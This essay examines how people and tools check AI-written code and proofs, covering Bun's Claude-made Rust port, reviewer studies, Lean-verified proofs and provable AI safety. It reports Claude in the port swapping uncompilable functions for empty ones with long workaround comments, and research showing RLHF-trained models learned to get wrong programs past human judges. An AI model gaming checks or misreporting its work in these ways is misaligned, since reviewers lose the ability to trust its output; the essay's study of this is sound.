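*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir et al., 2025) reviews 126 studies of faults in AI-generated code. In one survey it describes, 34 practitioners and researchers said that syntax errors were the easiest to deal with. The hardest to diagnose were misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions, and missed edge cases. Human programmers make these mistakes too, and code that contains them may look normal.

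Readers miss some errors because a line's effect can depend on a distant part of the program. Suppose a function adds up each customer's invoices, and code in another file stores refunds in the same list as positive amounts. The total will be too high for any customer who has had a refund. Someone who reads only the function will find nothing wrong with it, and someone who reads only the other file may think it a reasonable way to store refunds. A program with 10 functions has 45 pairs that might conflict like this, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million. Good design keeps most parts from affecting each other, but a reader still has to check whether it has succeeded.

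Bun's port from Zig to Rust contains a real example. Programmers often write assertions, which are lines that stop a program if some condition is false. One of Bun's assertions also added a file to a list that the program needed later. Zig runs that code in every version of the program, but the Rust assertion Claude chose is removed from the version that users receive, together with everything inside it. That version therefore never added the file, and for some projects a feature that updates a web page while its author edits it stopped working. The versions that developers use for testing still worked.

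A programmer comparing the two lines would have seen nearly the same words in the same order. By July 2026, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Comparing a translation with its original is normally a very good way to check it, but it is least effective for faults like these.

Other faults matter only under rare conditions. Some text files store each character in two bytes, so a complete file has an even number of bytes. When Bun read such a file with an odd number, the old version ignored the last byte and the new one crashed. A reader would have noticed this only by thinking of damaged files while reading the relevant line. The port also reduced the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Most projects never come near either limit, but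 some reached the lower one. A comment beside the new number described it as a placeholder, which a reader could have seen by reaching that line among a million others.

Then there are numbers that are wrong only by the convention of a field. Suppose an insurer charges for part of a year with this formula:

$$\text{charge} = \text{annual premium} \times \frac{\text{days of cover}}{365}$$

The program divides by 365, so in a leap year it charges £122.33 for 61 days of cover at an annual premium of £732. If the contract requires dividing by the actual number of days in the year, 366, the right charge is £122.00. The program's arithmetic is correct, and some financial contracts do fix the divisor at 365. A reader of the code can suspect the divisor, but has to check the contract to know whether it is wrong. The two methods give the same answer in three years out of four, so tests may not reveal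 the difference.

Names and comments cause a different problem, because they tell readers what to expect before they have looked at the code. Here is an invented function:

```python
def remove_duplicates(names):
    """Return the names with all repeats removed."""
    return [n for i, n in enumerate(names) if i == 0 or n != names[i - 1]]
```

The last line keeps a name if it differs from the one immediately before it. Given Ana, Ana and Ben, the function returns Ana and Ben, as its name implies, but given Ana, Ben and Ana, it returns all three. This doesn't matter as long as the rest of the program always sorts the names first. If someone later removes the sorting, the function will start to fail although nobody has changed it.

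Comments affect what programmers do with code from language models. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-written solutions to a problem, some with comments and some without, and measured how closely the programmers' own submissions resembled them. The comments made a significant difference at every level of expertise, though the experiment didn't measure how many faults the programmers missed. Sumner came to treat long comments as a warning. At one stage, when functions would not compile, Claude was replacing them with empty ones and adding long explanations of its workarounds. He told the reviewing models to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

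A reader could find the fault in `remove_duplicates` in a few seconds by asking what happens when two equal names are not next to each other. But nobody can ask every such question about every function in a program with hundreds of thousands of lines, so readers have to choose which lines to check closely, and a line that looks ordinary doesn't seem to need much checking.

### Experiments on human reviewers

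Reviewing code was difficult long before language models wrote any. In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues reported an experiment in which 30 developers reviewed a small web application with seven known security weaknesses. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. By the 3/N rule, it is unlikely that more than about 10% of similar reviewers would find them all. The developers may still have been careful, since a reviewer with an independent 70% chance of finding each weakness would find all seven only about 8% of the time.

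A newer experiment comes close to keeping a program's text the same and changing only its origin. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh, Sovrano and colleagues asked 385 participants to review code and decide whether to accept a proposed revision. The researchers varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or to AI. Some revisions were correct and some were not. Reviewers accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and the researchers found no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity.

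This supports the view that what readers miss depends more on the text than on its author, though the experiment may have failed to detect a small effect of authorship. Each participant also judged only one short revision, accepting or rejecting it with a single action, and people may behave differently when maintaining a whole program.

There is some evidence that readers check code more carefully when they know a language model wrote it. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang, Chen and colleagues tracked people's eye movements as they checked and repaired faulty code from GitHub's Copilot. Those who knew the code came from a language model were better at both checking and repairing it. Their eyes searched the code more, and they seemed to find the work more demanding. They also used tools for tracing a name through the program about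 4.6 times on average, compared with 2.8 times for the others, though that difference could easily be chance. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, note that the experiment had only 28 participants, all students. They also describe an older experiment in which 37 students were slightly less likely to accept changes labelled as machine-written.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A label doesn't show readers where a fault is, but it may lead them to look harder. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, people had to repair the code, so looking harder had an obvious use. When the decision takes one click, a label may not be enough to get anyone to open another file.

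### What reviewers want from an AI-written change

Reviewers say they treat AI-written changes differently from human-written ones. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking them the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Nearly 65% said they started with less trust in the AI-written ones, and about 11% with more. The difference was about the same among experienced and inexperienced reviewers.

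| Reviewers' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| They approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| They block a change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They rewrite some of the difficult logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Many reviewers rely on the author when they review a human-written change. Almost 78% said that the author's record affected their trust, and about 53% said that they sometimes verified difficult logic by trusting the author's reasoning. Only 15% said they would trust difficult AI-written logic because it had passed its tests. So doubt about the author leads reviewers to ask for more evidence from the program, as they should according to the argument from checking. But they most want to reason through the critical cases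 themselves, which is the slowest way to get evidence.

Rahman and colleagues asked what made AI-written changes harder to approve, and 158 respondents gave reasons. The most common reason, given by 40.5%, was that the code might not fit the rest of the project or the rules of the business. About 29% said that the code could look right and still be wrong, and about 27% mentioned the size of the changes or the amount of reviewing. Much the same problems make faults easy to overlook in anyone's code.

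Passing the tests does not remove the difference either. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers whether they would accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automatic tests. The gap was largest for refactors, which reorganise a program without changing what it does. For these, 146 respondents rated AI-written changes lower than human-written ones, and 21 rated them higher. For changes that only added tests, the figures were 81 and 39. The question about AI always came second and mentioned additional human explanation, so the order and wording of the questions may account for part of the gap. Still, the ports of Bun and GitHub's software are enormous changes of the kind that worried these reviewers most.

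Survey answers may not match what people do at work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that public GitHub projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. The fall seems to show growing caution, though another study the paper cites found that individual reviewers approve more and comment less as they get used to agents. In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent for it, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Whether AI-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

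### Training a model on human approval

Reviewers' mistakes can also affect the programs that later models write. Developers often train language models by having people judge their answers and adjusting the weights to make approval more likely. A wrong program that gets approved earns the same reward as a right one, so the training also favours whatever makes wrong programs acceptable to the judges.

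In the 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, without asking them to mislead anyone, and then had people judge the models' answers within a few minutes. On programming problems, the training made the models no better at writing correct programs, but it raised the proportion of wrong programs that people accepted by 18.3 percentage points.

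The human judges here are flawed evaluators, and training exploits their flaws just as an evolutionary search would. Training makes the judges accept wrong programs more often, without necessarily raising the proportion of programs that are right. The judges had little time, and people with more time would presumably have accepted fewer wrong programs. But hardly anyone can spend long on each part of an 800,000-line program.

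So the author's training matters somewhat to a reader, although it doesn't make a given program harder to read. A reader who has checked a program and found nothing wrong should be less reassured if its author was trained to satisfy readers like them. Iyengar found a similar pattern with automatic tests, where wrong programs from stronger models passed more often. A model trained on test results rather than human approval would avoid the human judges' particular mistakes, but it could learn to exploit gaps in the tests.

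### Reviewers with time to read everything

An obvious reply is that people no longer have to do the reading, because a language model can read a million lines in a fraction of the time a person would need and spend as much time on the last file as on the first. In Bun's port, two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code Claude wrote. The reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning of the copy that had written it, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong.

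Long generated programs can contain serious faults that are easy to miss. One program handed a block of memory to another component, which would release it a moment later. But the program also released the memory immediately, so the component would have used memory that was no longer available and then released it a second time. The code compiled without errors and looked plausible, and a tired human reader could easily have missed the fault.

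How much AI reviewers miss seems to depend heavily on what they need to know. Zietsman (2026) ran three experiments in March 2026, each with five short functions. He planted one fault in every function and had a model review each function five times. In the first experiment, Claude found every fault in all five reviews. These were textbook faults, such as forgetting that most century years are not leap years.

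The second experiment used code that was wrong only by the convention of some field. Claude still found the fixed 365-day divisor in an insurance formula in all five reviews. Zietsman points out that programmers know a 365 in code as a common sign of trouble. Claude also found errors in applying tax bands and in an aircraft maintenance rule every time, and an error in valuing a company's shares four times out of five. But it never found the fault in a function that estimated an interest rate between two known rates. Halfway between 2% and 4%, the function gave 3%, as most people would expect. The convention Zietsman had in mind uses the logarithms of the rates, which gives about 2.83%. In all five reviews, Claude judged the function correct and instead questioned whether the data was in order.

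In the third experiment, Zietsman used four AI reviewers, including OpenAI's Codex and Amazon Q, a coding assistant that runs on a version of Claude. The table gives the number of reviews, out of five, in which each reviewer found the fault.

| What the function dealt with | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| The start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
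| Which medical code may be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| An electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function gave jets a reserve of 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30, the reverse of the actual rule. Claude stated in all five reviews that the swapped numbers were the official ones. The medical function broke the rule that the main diagnosis cannot be a code for the external cause of an injury, such as a fall. No model found that fault in any review.

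These experiments used only 15 functions in total, too few to give reliable detection rates. Zietsman also chose the faults to test his hypothesis, so they do not represent the faults that programs usually contain. Small clues could make a large difference, as when Amazon Q found the fault in the gas function every time until Zietsman removed an unused line that hinted at it. All of the functions were faulty, so the results do not show how often the same models would have objected to correct code. Newer models may also know conventions that these ones did not.

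In 19 of the 20 combinations of reviewer and function in the table, the reviewer found the fault either every time or never. Claude's overall rate in this experiment was 60% because it found three of the faults every time and the other two never. Asking it to review the functions another hundred times would probably have made little difference.

### Blind spots that author and reviewer share

The separate reviewers in Bun's port could not repeat the author's reasoning, because they never saw it. But they had the same weights as the author, so they presumably lacked the same knowledge. One developer in the survey by Dorner and colleagues expected AI review of AI-written code to fail for this reason: "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it."

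An author can make a mistake that it would recognise if it were looking for one, which is why Claude's reviewers caught many of Claude's mistakes in Bun. A shared blind spot is a problem mainly when the mistake comes from a false belief or a missing fact. The clearest example is Claude's confident defence of the wrong fuel rule. If Claude had written that function itself from the same belief, its reviewers would have approved it.

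Using models from different companies helped a little in Zietsman's third experiment. Claude and Codex found and missed exactly the same faults, but Gemini found the one involving the fuel rule, which they had missed, and the four reviewers together found four of the five faults. Amazon Q found nothing that Claude missed, and in at least some reviews it missed two faults that Claude always found. Zietsman also cites research on generating tests in which language models' errors clustered more tightly than human errors. But four programmers who had never worked in a hospital would probably also have missed the rule about diagnoses.

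The disagreement over Bun is partly about how much this checking is worth. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) objects that the case for releasing a million "unreviewed" lines depends on the test suite catching everything. If the tests were that good, he asks, why did the Zig version have so many faults? Kelley leads the Zig project, which Bun has left, and much of his post is about a personal dispute with Sumner, but the validity of this objection doesn't depend on who makes it. The port passed the whole test suite, which includes more than a million separate checks, and still had at least 19 new faults.

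Calling the code "unreviewed" is not quite fair, because Claude reviewed every line twice, and Sumner says he read a lot of the code beside the original and checked whether the reviewers were catching real differences. Rust's compiler also rejects many of the memory errors that had troubled the old version, even those the tests miss. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new one fixes. His team has also run Bun's parsers, which interpret text in various formats, on automatically generated inputs 100 billion times, leading to about 15 fixes. Nineteen bugs in a million lines is a small number for any port, but it includes only those that somebody has noticed.

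Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, accept that people cannot inspect everything agents produce. They propose that developers instead inspect the evidence for relying on the code, including the agent's main decisions, assumptions and uncertainties. They have not tested this idea, and its value would depend on the kind of evidence. A developer can rerun a test without trusting the agent that supplied it, but has to trust an agent's report that it made no risky assumptions. "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code," one respondent told Rahman and colleagues.

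An accident in Zietsman's second experiment suggests that people could make better use of their time by writing down the conventions a program should follow. In his first attempt, the description at the top of each function stated the convention for its code. The reviewer could just compare the code with the description, so Zietsman had to remove the conventions and start again. In practice, though, such descriptions would be very useful. A person who knows the rule about diagnoses can write it down in one sentence, and a model can then check every relevant line of the program against it.

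When a rule has never been published, a person still has to know that it matters, because a model can't learn this by reading. For example, a company may have decided that customers who joined before 2019 keep their old prices, but only a manager remembers the decision. If a model writes a program that charges everyone the new price, the program will look sensible, and any reviewer from outside the company, human or AI, will probably approve it. Once the manager has written the rule down, programmers can turn it into a test or, for some programs, into a statement that a machine can prove.

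## What a machine-checked proof settles and what it leaves to trust

A proof that a program meets its specification can cover every possible input, including those that no tester or reader thought of. A fairly small piece of software can check every step of the proof, so both the program and the proof can come from a language model that nobody trusts. The user then has to trust only the specification and whatever checked the proof, though both need more attention than one might expect.

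### Code that arrives with its own proof

An operating system can run an outside program faster if it lets the program work in the system's own protected memory, but a faulty or malicious program could then do great damage. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed that the system accept such a program from anyone who attaches a proof that the program obeys published safety rules. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes the procedure in detail.

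1. The user publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory.
2. The author writes the program and notes what stays true each time it goes round a loop.
3. Software works through the program's instructions and produces a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. The author finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the program.
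5. The user's computer works out the formula again from the program it has received, and checks that the attached proof really proves it.
6. If the proof is valid, the user can run the program any number of times without further safety checks.

Finding the proof may be very hard, but the author does that. If someone tampers with the program on its way to the user, the formula usually changes and the proof fails. An altered program that still passes is also safe. So the user does not need to know who wrote the program or who has handled it since.

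Necula's main example also shows how little such a proof may guarantee. The example is a short routine, handwritten in machine instructions, that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy requires it to read only valid memory and, if it finishes, to return a whole number. A routine that ignored the list and always returned 0 would also pass. Necula wanted to protect the rest of the system, not to guarantee a correct sum, but a user who heard only that the routine came "with a proof" might expect the sum to be correct.

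A check's trusted base is the set of parts that must be right for the check to count. Here those parts are the policy, the proof checker and the software that turns the program into a formula. That software can be large. In a later commercial version by Cedilla Systems, it had 23,000 lines of C. A fault in it could produce the wrong formula, and a valid proof of that formula would not show that the program follows the policy.

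### Checking each answer

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, instead check a program's answers as they come, without proving the program correct. Their checker is a second program that can run the first on other inputs. It must accept the answers of a program that is always right, and it must reject any given wrong answer with high probability.

One of their examples concerns networks of dots joined by lines. The question is whether two such networks are really the same one with the dots rearranged. Suppose the program answers that they are different, and nobody has an easy way to confirm this. The checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its dots, and asks the program whether the result matches the first network. If the networks are different, a correct program will always get this right. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of one looks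 just like a shuffled copy of the other, so the program can do no better than guess. A wrong answer survives 20 rounds of this with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.000001$$

Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to be substantially faster than any program that solves the problem. A checker that fast cannot just solve the problem again in the same way, so it is less likely to repeat the program's mistakes.

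A checker of this kind detects a wrong answer but does not supply the right one. That is fine for someone comparing networks at a desk, but much less so for a pilot whose landing software has just failed its check. A proof completed before take-off can rule out the failure.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Either method can only be as good as its specification. Suppose someone asks a model for a program that sorts a list of numbers, along with a proof that the output is always in order:

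$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_n$$

where the y's are the numbers in the output. The model returns this:

```python
def sort(items):
    return []
```

A specification for a sorting program might require only that the numbers in the output be in order. A program that returns an empty list for every input meets that specification, because an empty list has no two numbers out of order. The proof is trivial, and a proof checker will rightly accept it. The mistake is in the specification, which should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

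The correction is easy to get wrong too. If the specification requires only that every number in the input appears in the output, and vice versa, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still pass. The specification has to require that each number appears the same number of times in both. Even then, a program that runs for ever might pass, because many specifications, like Necula's policy, cover only what a program returns if it finishes. If the program sorts customer records by surname, the specification also has to determine whether two customers called Smith stay in their original order.

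Anyone who reads this program will notice the problem immediately, but they would be much less likely to notice one missing condition among several hundred describing a 50,000-line program. An evolutionary search would make the problem worse, because a program that returns nothing is easy to find and even easier to prove correct. A proof checker's false-pass rate is almost zero for programs that break the specification as written, but 100% for programs that meet it and still don't do what people want.

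### Seventeen million lines

Mathematicians have recently applied this kind of checking to very long proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People used to write formal proofs by hand. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by AI in 11 days.

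Fermat's theorem and the next case both use Lean, a programming language in which proofs are written as code and checked by a program called the kernel. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean long. At 400 lines an hour, the reading rate assumed earlier for code, one person would need about 21 years of full-time work to read it. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct.

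Nobody had read it all, and nobody needed to. People had to examine four much smaller things.

- *The statement.* The hypothesis concerns the points s at which a function called zeta equals zero. In Lean it takes a single line, which amounts to

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

- *The definitions.* The statement is only right if "zeta" and "complex number" mean in Lean what they mean to mathematicians. These definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library that experts had already vetted.
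- *The axioms.* A Lean file can introduce new assumptions, and with a bad one it can prove anything. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.
- *The checkers.* Several people had written checkers independently, in different programming languages, and these accepted the proof as well as Lean's own kernel.

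Two separate tools also confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines was exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. The checkers worked on an exported copy that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere. One of them checked the copy, which is about 62 gigabytes, in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Sutherland used Claude to run his checks, and the proof itself was found with Claude. He published the files and the commands, so anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the checks without it.

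The Riemann hypothesis is unusually convenient because its statement is short. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, gives an example of a faulty statement. One natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is to say that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove it. A statement that is accidentally too weak, as with the sorting program, is more dangerous because someone can prove it and stop there.

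Longer statements are harder to check. A reader who wants to know what Axiom Math proved when it formalised the classification of finite simple groups has to rely on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the hardest of them. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the company managed to prove it. The theorem gives a complete list of the groups of a certain kind, so a wrong definition would probably have put a wrong group on the list or left a real one off, and the proof would have failed. Most programs lack this safeguard, since a wrong specification for a payroll system, for example, can still be consistent.

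Lean code released with a paper does not always include a statement of the paper's main theorem. Xena counts about 38 such cases among the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always included it, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it, so acceptance does not show that the written version was right. They give OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow as an example where the written and Lean versions don't correspond. Such a mismatch need not cast doubt on a theorem that Lean has checked, as long as the theorem's statement is correct, but it matters to anyone who wants to learn from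 the written proof. Programmers would have the same trouble with a design document that describes a different program from the verified one.

### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the disproof, but it was wrong. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof got past both checkers because they had unrelated faults. He adds that the version of nanoda was a week old and that its fault had already been fixed. Lean's developers had a fix for the kernel an hour after they received the report.

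Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the first had let through. But after the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in security to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and according to de Moura, nanoda caught every one the AI found. These mistakes came from a deliberate search and had not led anyone to accept a false proof, but the result suggests that the two checkers seldom have the same faults.

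Other software around the kernel can also cause errors. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, showed that Lean could appear to accept a nonsensical short proof of Fermat's theorem because of a fault in how it handled text, not in the kernel's logic. Lean's developers have fixed it as well. Such faults are a good reason to export an important proof and check it again elsewhere, as people did with the Riemann hypothesis.

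The developers' most ambitious response was to have AI write a checker and prove it sound. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how he began working on this with Claude in July and abandoned his first design after a few weeks because it was too slow. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Claude wrote the eventual checker, con-leche, and proved, under Breitner's close supervision, that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. So con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one or something goes wrong when the program runs. It also uses 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

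Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a fault in that kernel could in principle have led it to accept an invalid proof. But the fault would have had to affect this particular proof and hide a real mistake in con-leche. Breitner says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

Con-leche is among the best examples so far of verified software written by AI, yet its theorem has the same kind of gap as the specification for the sorting program, because a checker that rejected every proof would also satisfy the theorem. This gap has mattered in practice, since the version of con-leche that came with Lean could not check the Riemann proof, which used a kind of definition it did not support. A newer version accepted the proof. The theorem shows that con-leche won't accept a false proof, but people know it is useful because they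 have run it on Mathlib and other large proofs.

### Certainty without understanding

Even a flawless check may not help people understand why a theorem is true. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the most famous prize in mathematics, accept that AI can now solve major problems. They object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. Traditionally, a solution to a famous problem was a sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. This process may break down if companies announce solutions faster than anyone can understand them.

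Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, similarly complains that the solutions themselves are often cryptic and full of unnecessary calculation. He finds current models much better at solving problems than at explaining the answers to people. A cryptic proof may be correct and even contain important new ideas, but he thinks writing down an impenetrable solution is hardly progress at all.

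Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that no single mathematician can fully absorb the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups either. A community of mathematicians may be able to interpret AI's proofs over time. That seems plausible, and the Lean community expects people to start explaining the ideas in the Riemann proof. This gives us reason to hope that the opacity will be temporary, but it doesn't show that the proofs aren't opaque now.

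The disagreement is about lost reasons, not about whether the proofs justify believing the theorems. Similarly, it should be easy to prove that a packing program built around c14 never overfills a bin, but the proof would not explain why c14 packs bins so well. The proof would be enough for a user who only worries about overfilled bins, but not for an engineer who has to adapt the program to a new warehouse.

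### Why programs are harder than theorems

Mathematicians have agreed for generations on what the Riemann hypothesis states, though nobody has proved it. Few people have an equally precise statement of what the software they use should do. A shop can easily write down whether a discount applies to an order of exactly £100 once somebody has thought of the question, but it has hundreds of such rules and some may conflict. Nobody knows how to write a full specification for a program that judges whether film reviews are favourable. People also change their minds about what they want after seeing a program at work.

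Even with a perfect specification, no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether the program meets it. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in the early 1950s for every property of what programs compute, such as sorting correctly, except properties that all programs have or none do.

1. Suppose there were a procedure D that could examine any program and always tell, correctly, whether it sorts every list.
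2. Take any program P and any input x. Build a new program Q that first runs P on x and ignores the result, then sorts whatever list it has been given by a method known to work.
3. If P eventually stops on x, Q sorts every list. If P runs for ever, Q never returns anything, so it doesn't sort.
4. By applying D to Q, we could therefore find out whether P stops on x.
5. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can find this out for every program and input, so D cannot exist.

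The theorem rules out a single procedure that works on *all* programs, including ones built to be awkward, but programmers can still prove that an ordinary sorting program is correct. Proof-carrying code avoids this difficulty because the author has to find a proof and supply it with the program, and the user only has to check it, which is a routine procedure. If a model can't find a proof for one program, the user can ask it to write another that is easier to reason about.

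Rice's theorem applies equally to programs that people write, so any difficulty it causes for generated code is not inherited from the model.

### How well verified software has held up

The best-known test of a verified program came out of testing ordinary compilers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and looked for disagreements. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes silently produced wrong instructions from a valid program.

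One of these was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of the program. Yang and colleagues found faults in CompCert, some of them in parts that the proof did not cover. But in the middle stages, which the proof covered and which mostly rework a program to make it run faster, they found errors in all the other compilers and none in CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong translations. This is impressive evidence, especially because they had used about six years of computing time looking for faults and had no stake in the proof.

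Another fault in CompCert shows that a proof can miss an error even in code it covers. When a program needed a lot of memory at once, CompCert could generate an instruction containing a number too large for the space allotted to it. The formal description of the processor omitted this limit, so the proof was correct for a processor slightly different from the real one. The next tool in the chain rejected the oversized number.

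In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy examined three systems that coordinate several computers, all with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 faults. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None was in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Most arose where proved code interacted with unproved code, for example when exchanging messages with the operating system, and others came from the specifications and the verification tools. The researchers then built tests for these places that could detect 13 of the 16 faults automatically.

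The two investigations agree more than a quick reading suggests. In both, the proofs worked as intended, and the faults were in what people had assumed or left out. Testers of a verified system can therefore concentrate on its edges and assumptions instead of spreading their effort evenly over every line.

Until recently, proofs like these were impractical for most projects. To measure how much of the work language models could take over, Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications for *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) and asked models to write programs together with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in a language called Dafny, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny automates much of each proof, which probably explains a good part of the difference, though the tasks also differed. Most of the programs were short. A year later, Claude wrote and verified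 con-leche, a fast checker that people use for real work, with an expert guiding it throughout.

Verified software also needs maintenance. Lean's developers are currently simplifying the logic that its kernel implements, and de Moura describes Breitner making the same changes to con-leche and repairing its proof each time. When a verified program changes, its old proof fails to check. This is inconvenient but much safer than relying on old test results, which may look reassuring for a while after a change.

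### Could proofs make AI itself safe?

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue for using this method far more widely. They say people should build powerful AI so that it provably meets requirements set by humans, and that no other approach can guarantee safety. An AI could search for the proofs, and people would need to trust only a simple checker, not the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro also hope that researchers will learn to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program, which would be easier to prove things about. The method is attractive largely because even a superintelligent AI cannot produce a valid proof of something false, so the method doesn't get weaker as AI gets more capable.

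Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that such proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, where the dangers are. Proving that a machine will not hurt anyone requires a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings, and the proof applies to the real machine only as far as the model is accurate. Dickson argues that for the most serious threats, such as engineered diseases, no existing models or measurements are close to good enough, and that better AI is unlikely to change this soon.

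A programmer could prove that an insulin pump's software never orders more than a set dose in any hour. They could not prove in the same way that the patient will be safe, because that also depends on whether the sensor reads blood sugar correctly, whether the tube is blocked, and what the patient has eaten. The proof is still well worth having because it removes one way the pump could kill someone, and engineers can use tests and spare sensors to address the others.

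Tegmark and Omohundro were right to expect that AI would soon write proofs far longer than people could manage. The Riemann proof does not answer Dickson's objection, though, because nothing in it depends on the physical world. His objection also has little force against more modest uses, such as proving that a program can't send a user's files over the internet, because nearly everything that matters in those cases happens inside a computer. As for the larger proposal, even if proofs are the only way to guarantee safety, that doesn't mean a guarantee is available.

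### Clean source code and a corrupt compiler

People read and prove things about source code, but computers run the compiler's translation of it. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the 1984 lecture mentioned earlier, Ken Thompson explained how a compiler could turn a harmless program into a harmful one. Suppose a compiler recognises the program that checks passwords and adds a secret password to the translation. Nobody could find it by reading the password program, but the trick would still be visible in the compiler's own source code. The attacker therefore adds a second trick, which puts both tricks into the result whenever the corrupt compiler translates a compiler. The attacker can then delete every trace from the source code, because anyone who translates the clean source with the corrupt compiler will get another corrupt compiler.

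If the compiler is untrustworthy, neither careful reading nor a proof about the source code is enough to justify trusting the compiled program, whether a trusted colleague or a language model wrote the source.

David A. Wheeler's answer is called diverse double-compiling. It needs a second compiler, preferably one with no history in common with the suspect one.

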